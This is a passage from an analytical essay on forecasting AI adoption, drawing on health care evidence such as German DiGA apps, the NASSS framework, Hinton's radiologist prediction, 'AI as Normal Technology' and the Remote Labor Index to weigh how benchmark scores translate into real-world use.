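The simplest correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This changes the rate from 14 out of 14 to 15 out of 16, or 94%. For the ten apps that entered before April 2024, it gives 11 out of 12, or 92%. The correction shrinks as real cases accumulate, so 140 survivors out of 140 would give 99%.

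The same adjustment helps with likelihood ratios, such as the infinite ratio for early proof when permanently listed DiGA are compared with deleted ones. Adding one app to each of the four groups reduces it to 5.4, while adding half an app, another common choice, gives about 10. The choice between the two is arbitrary but nearly doubles the result, so there are too few apps to support a precise ratio.

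This kind of correction can't fix a badly chosen reference class. Neither 94% nor 5.4 applies to the chest X-ray program, because it can stay on the American market without proving a benefit. The German figures also cover however long each app had been on the register, not a fixed 34 months.

### Checklists of adoption barriers

Step 5 relies heavily on judgement, and a structured checklist might make it more consistent. The best-known one for health technology is NASSS, which stands for non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Adoption*, developed it from 28 earlier frameworks and six British programmes, including video appointments and GPS trackers for people with cognitive impairment. Users answer 19 questions in seven domains:

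| Domain | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|
| Condition | How predictable the illness is, and what other problems patients have |
| Technology | Whether it is dependable, what training it needs, and how easily another supplier could replace it |
| Value | Whether the maker has a business case and the buyer gets something worth the price |
| Adopters | What staff, patients and carers would have to do differently |
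| Organisation | Whether it has spare capacity, support among staff and a simple funding decision |
| Wider context | Whether regulators, payers and professional bodies are in favour |
| Change over time | Whether the technology and the service can adapt |

Each answer is simple, complicated or complex. Complicated means having many parts that behave predictably, while complex means the parts behave unpredictably. In the six programmes, complicated projects were difficult but possible to carry out, and those that were complex in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed".

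This apparent forecasting rule came from the same six programmes that shaped the NASSS framework. Greenhalgh and colleagues also tried NASSS on ten further projects, but only briefly, to check that it seemed sensible to the people involved. They offered it as a way to spot technologies with little chance of wide adoption, but doubted that anyone could firmly predict which elements would prove critical.

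*Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2018) followed up on the same six cases. This time it found that highly complex programmes did not become mainstream or, if they did, "did not deliver key intended outputs". The added clause makes the rule harder to refute, because a programme that becomes routine can still count as a failure. The researchers also assessed complexity while the programmes were under way, and it is easy to call a project complex once it is visibly in trouble.

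*The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time* (Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 studies that had applied the framework up to the end of 2022. Thirty-three applied it retrospectively, 15 before the project, eight during it and one at several points. The 15 early studies mainly used it to inform the design of a service, not to record a probability and check it later. No published study appears to have scored NASSS forecasts against outcomes.

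The review also suggests why one of the most common barriers would be a weak predictor. Organisational problems, such as a lack of staff or equipment, came up in 47 of the 57 studies. If about half of the projects had failed, and every failure had such a problem, about two-thirds of the successes would have had one too. The likelihood ratio for failure would then be only about 1.5.

Retrospective studies, like lists of famous bankruptcies, tend to leave out the successes. Hellstrand Tang, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Complexity in Health Care Technology Bottom-Up Innovations*, applied a later version of the tool to four stalled Swedish projects and found most of the complexity in the surrounding organisation. They studied no successful projects, so they couldn't tell whether those were less complex. The exercise took more than 30 one-hour meetings, a lot of work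 for an adjustment to the forecast whose value is unknown.

That later version, NASSS-CAT, is meant for planning. *The NASSS-CAT Tools for Understanding, Guiding, Monitoring, and Researching Technology Implementation Projects* (Greenhalgh, Maylor and colleagues, 2020) explains that the original was designed for academic analysis. More prospective work is now appearing, including *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, which describes a four-year evaluation that used NASSS from the start. One project is too few to establish a success rate, but several dozen could be enough if their ratings were fixed at the start.

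Other researchers have tested checklists against results. In *Developing and testing a model to predict outcomes of organizational change*, Gustafson, Sainfort and colleagues built a model from experts' probability estimates and checked it on 221 health care improvement projects in three countries. Their data were retrospective, so people may have already known how a project ended when they described its weaknesses. A separate 2003 paper with the same title reports that an 11-factor Swedish model predicted many successes and failures. Such tests are unusual. Mettert, Dorsey and colleagues noted in a 2017 conference abstract that few measures used in this field had been shown to predict anything.

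NASSS is still useful as a source of questions. For the chest X-ray program, asking about funding would show whether the radiology department pays while any savings go to another department's budget. If so, the forecaster should lower the chance of payment for that reason, but not lower it again because the "organisation" domain was rated complex.

### Common mistakes

Four mistakes are common, and each leaves signs in the written forecast.

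- Forecasting the wrong outcome. The reasons given wouldn't settle the question. A forecast of earlier cancer diagnosis that rests on faster X-ray reports has this problem, as LungIMPACT showed.
- Treating clearance as a sales forecast. Revenue starts soon after the clearance date, and the forecast doesn't name a payer. All 16 suppliers in the English tenders had to meet the regulator's requirements before they could bid, and 14 of them won nothing in the networks studied.
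- Counting the same evidence twice. The forecast ends up higher than the success rate of any comparable group. Multiplying the ratio of 1.9 for having papers by the 1.4 for having only a few would put the imagined program's chance of listing at 94%, although 89% of such products survived.
- Ignoring changes in payment rules. The forecast gives a base rate without the years or the country it came from, or the chance of payment is the same whether or not a pending rule takes effect.

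## Whether the lessons carry over to AI outside health care

A forecaster who has watched good test results lead to little use in hospitals may want to discount the scores of AI in law, software or design too. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In health care, a tool's performance on tests was a weak guide to whether anyone used it and whether it helped.
2. The causes were payment, liability, poor fit with existing work, and the gap between test and practice.
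3. Other sectors share some of those causes.
4. So forecasters should discount benchmark scores in those sectors as well.

### Where the argument is weakest

The evidence that test results only weakly predict survival is thin, because the European radiology cohort was too small to distinguish no effect from a strong one. Most of the tools had also passed some kind of test before anyone counted them, so the health-care record can't show that performance is irrelevant, even if test results barely predict which marketed tools survive. Similarly, height barely predicts which professional basketball players will do best, but it matters a lot for becoming a professional.

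No study has measured how much each cause contributed. Payment is the best-supported cause, because use of Heartflow's plaque product grew rapidly when insurers began to cover it. Fear of lawsuits may have kept computer-aided mammography in use after the negative studies. But malpractice policies now often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), and that keeps fully autonomous software out of use.

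Other sectors probably share some of these causes, since almost every workplace has old computer systems and busy staff. That doesn't prove much about whether the lessons carry over, because a sector could share only the minor causes.

The conclusion should also say that a weak predictor is a reason to move a forecast of use less in either direction, not to lower it. AI scribes spread across American hospitals despite thin evidence, and a forecaster who predicted low use for every tool would have missed them. Forecasters should still lower their estimates of benefit, because effects usually shrank between the test and everyday practice.

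### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

The best-known forecast of this kind came in 2016 from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Inside Story quotes a longer version, in which he allowed that it might take ten.

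The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience. As he recalls it, Hinton reasoned that deep learning is a way of making predictions, that its success with images had set off the AI boom, and that diagnosing a scan looked like the same task. Two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage and didn't object.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training radiologists, which wasn't. The advice follows from the prediction only if hospitals would let software read scans without a radiologist and would then need fewer radiologists.

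Hinton's prediction about capability was partly right. By 2017 the model CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa. But most radiology models look for one finding on one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Hinton didn't specify a test, so when his prediction came true depends on the task. It came true almost at once for detecting pneumonia but much later, if at all, for reading any scan that arrives.

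Experts still disagree about that broader claim. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Katz and responds that AI isn't ready to replace them at any meaningful scale. If Katz is right, the main obstacle is regulation, which a government could change quickly.

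The claims about hospitals and jobs were wrong. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and Mousa reports that vacancy rates were the highest ever. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that radiologists were still in demand in late 2026, and estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of about 600 technologists, who perform the scans. Hinton's forecast wasn't about technologists, but the shortage suggests that demand for imaging remains strong.

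Mousa puts radiologists' average pay at $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the 2025 figure higher, at $571,000. American consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over the decade, so Mousa's figures imply a modest real increase of about 9%, despite predictions that the profession would disappear. Official projections of job growth are also modest, at 5% for radiology from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

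In a 2025 *New York Times* article, reprinted in The Star as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), Hinton said that his 2016 forecast was too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a commentary on a conservative website, reports that Hinton now admits his prediction about jobs was wrong.

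If American programmes had followed the advice and stopped recruiting trainee radiologists in 2016, the country would now have at least 5,000 fewer radiologists. Training takes about five years after medical school, so restarting the programmes wouldn't have filled the gap until the 2030s. Even a forecaster confident about the software should have wanted separate evidence about hospitals before giving that advice.

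### Why the jobs survived

Mousa's explanation starts with how radiologists spend their time. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent 36% of it interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If software took over all the image interpretation and nothing else changed, a hospital would need 64% as many radiologists.

But faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with digital images. If imaging rose as much after AI took over the reading, and radiologists' other work grew in proportion, hospitals would need about 2% more radiologists than before (0.64 × 1.6 ≈ 1.02).

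The answer depends heavily on the 36%. Some radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. For someone who spends 80% of the day reading, the same calculation gives 32%. Digital images also don't account for all of the 60% rise, because scanners were getting faster too.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that tasks explain the outcome. In slides for a World Bank conference, he notes that the projected growth in radiology doesn't seem to depend on any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI, and he suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

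Neither explanation has been fully tested in radiology yet. Only about half of American radiologists use AI, and they generally use it as an assistant. Hospitals were slow over the past decade to let AI read scans in place of radiologists, so their experience doesn't show what would happen to jobs if they did.

Radiology's success is less reassuring for people whose jobs lack its protections. Gans compares radiology to a canary in a coal mine, arguing that if a job this exposed to AI is thriving, people in other jobs should worry less. But unlike translators, radiologists are protected by a licence, a malpractice insurer that insists on a human signature, and rules that are much stricter for autonomous software than for software that assists them.

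### The case for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) makes the fullest case that the lesson carries over. It divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, adoption by individuals and firms, and the wider changes to organisations and laws that let most people benefit. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in the first doesn't necessarily speed up the others. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

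Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence on high-stakes settings includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime, insurance claims or child maltreatment. In most of them, organisations were still using simple statistical formulas that are decades old. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this mainly to safety concerns, because it is hard to check how a complex model will behave in every situation.

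Epic's sepsis model, one of their main examples, is part of the health record, so it can't help to show that the record applies elsewhere. The list of 50 is better evidence, but it may reflect a limit on capability rather than slow adoption. Complex models may predict people's behaviour hardly any better than simple ones do, in which case agencies had little reason to switch.

They find that ordinary work changes slowly too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before it saved them much.

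Kapoor and Narayanan are also sceptical of benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to score but changes little about legal work. Drafting a good court filing would matter far more, but it has no single correct answer. They therefore expect the tasks that are easiest to measure to be the least informative about professional work.

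*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow would be no reason to doubt this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* repeated the argument about jobs in May 2026. News about capabilities can't refute this view, so a fair test has to use data on adoption. The 2024 figure for working hours is now over two years old, and a new one would be more useful to a forecaster than another exam score.

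### The case against

General-purpose assistants have avoided several of the obstacles that held medical tools back, such as needing an insurer to pay or a regulator to give permission. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that benchmarks often miss practical usefulness and that institutions change slowly, but argues that Kapoor and Narayanan still understate AI's impact.

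A weekly user may ask only one question, so user counts are a poor measure of how much work AI does. People with access to a better model also may not use it. Fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and 7% of paying ones were using its reasoning models daily before GPT-5 came out in 2025, according to O'Reilly. GPT-5 chose the right model automatically, and use of reasoning models then rose dramatically, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their guide. The earlier figures are therefore weak support for slow diffusion, because the obstacle was the menu for choosing models, not habits that take years to change.

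A firm can also spread the cost of a general model over many uses. If a firm spends $50,000 to install and check an AI tool, and each use saves $20,000 a year, a tool with one use pays for itself in two and a half years. A model with ten uses would take three months if the firm had to install and check it only once.

That is too optimistic, because a model that summarises contracts well may be poor at spotting fraud. If half of the $50,000 is for checking, and the firm has to repeat the checks for each use, the total is $275,000 and the payback time is about 16 months. The general model is still the better investment, but by a much smaller margin. Health care is an extreme case because the checks there are so expensive.

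Capable agents might also reduce the cost of installation. In England's chest-imaging programme, an agent could have compared the suppliers' bids and written much of the code that connected the software to each hospital's systems. But it couldn't have decided who is responsible when the software misses a tumour, or persuaded one department to pay for software that saves another department money. I expect agents to shorten delays caused by skilled work more than those caused by disputes over money or blame.

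The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects capabilities to advance much faster than this debate has generally assumed. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

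The record of AI tools in health care is a poor reason to doubt the forecast about research, because an AI laboratory pays for its own tools, uses them itself, can rebuild its systems around them and needs no billing code. But these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Predicting rapid change in hospitals or courts also requires assuming that such AI will get past the remaining barriers. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that many of the limits are outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. Others argue that AI better than any expert would be so valuable that governments and firms would change their rules to get it.

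Neither side can settle this with the medical tools of the past decade, because most of them offered a modest gain on one task. Nobody has yet seen how an insurer or a hospital responds to a much larger gain.

### A benchmark made from paid work

Some newer benchmarks come closer to real jobs than exams do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's.

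In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

| Step between test and use | Does the index cover it? |
|---|---|
| The task is one that somebody paid for | Yes |
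| The agent completes the whole job | Yes |
| People compare the result with a professional's | Yes |
| The client works out what they want | No, the brief is already written |
| The client asks for changes | No |
| The work has to fit into a team or a company's own systems | Mostly no |
| The client can tell good work from bad | No, trained evaluators do this |
| Somebody pays, and somebody is liable for mistakes | No |

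A score on this index should therefore be adjusted downward less than an exam score, because it already reflects several ways work can go wrong. But it doesn't measure how many clients would hire an agent, and it leaves out jobs that depend on continual contact with other people, such as tutoring or managing a project.

The discount shouldn't be a fixed fraction either. Suppose that a freelancer charges $200 for a job, an attempt by an agent costs $10, and the client spends $40 worth of time checking it. If the work isn't good enough, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost per job depends on the agent's success rate:

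- At 2.5%, it is $245, so the client is better off ignoring the agent.
- At 21%, it is $208, which is still slightly worse than hiring the freelancer.
- At 41.3%, it is about $167, a saving of 16%.

The break-even point is 25%. A rising score would have had no effect on a sensible client until it passed that level, after which every further point saves money. A forecaster who saw little use in 2025 and assumed it would stay low could be badly wrong a year later.

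The result also depends on the cost of checking. If checking costs $100 instead of $40, even the 41.3% agent loses money, at about $227 per job. Checking a logo takes a minute, but an engineer may need most of a day to check a structural drawing and may have to sign it. This is one reason a similar score could lead to rapid adoption in graphic design and hardly any in architecture.

### When health care is a good guide

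The health record is most useful for settings that work like health care. These five features seem to matter most:

| Feature | Health care is a better guide if | Health care is a poorer guide if |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | An insurer, a government or another third party pays | The user pays, or the tool is free |
| Liability | A licensed person has to answer for mistakes | Mistakes are cheap or easy to reverse |
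| Buyer and user | Managers buy the tool for staff, who can ignore it | The same person chooses it and uses it |
| Integration | Each site has to connect it to its own systems | It works in a browser or on ordinary files |
| Results | The benefit takes years to appear | The user can see at once whether it worked |

Some familiar cases outside health care fit this pattern. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Meta, which owns both networks, pays for the software, runs it on its own systems and can reverse a mistaken removal. Kapoor and Narayanan name copywriters and translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. People in both jobs receive and deliver much of their work as ordinary files. But the outcomes of these cases were already known, so they can't be used to estimate likelihood ratios for the features.

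Third-party payment held Pear back but made computer-aided mammography almost universal. Outside health care, use also depends heavily on the payer's decision, so a forecaster should find out what the payer is likely to do before looking at the score.

With an AI reading tutor for schools, the district pays, teachers decide whether to use it, every district has different software, and the effect on reading may take years to measure. The English hospitals are a reasonable starting point for forecasting whether such a tool will be in use. Of those hospitals, 65% were using their chest-imaging software 18 months after the contracts were due. The forecast for the tutor could be somewhat higher, because the districts that sign up may be keener than the hospitals were, and a tutor's mistake does less harm than a missed cancer.

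A coding assistant that a programmer pays for is almost the opposite case. The programmer can try it today, run its code to see whether it works, and cancel next month. For such a tool, a forecaster should give the hospital record very little weight and look at how many programmers renew their subscriptions.
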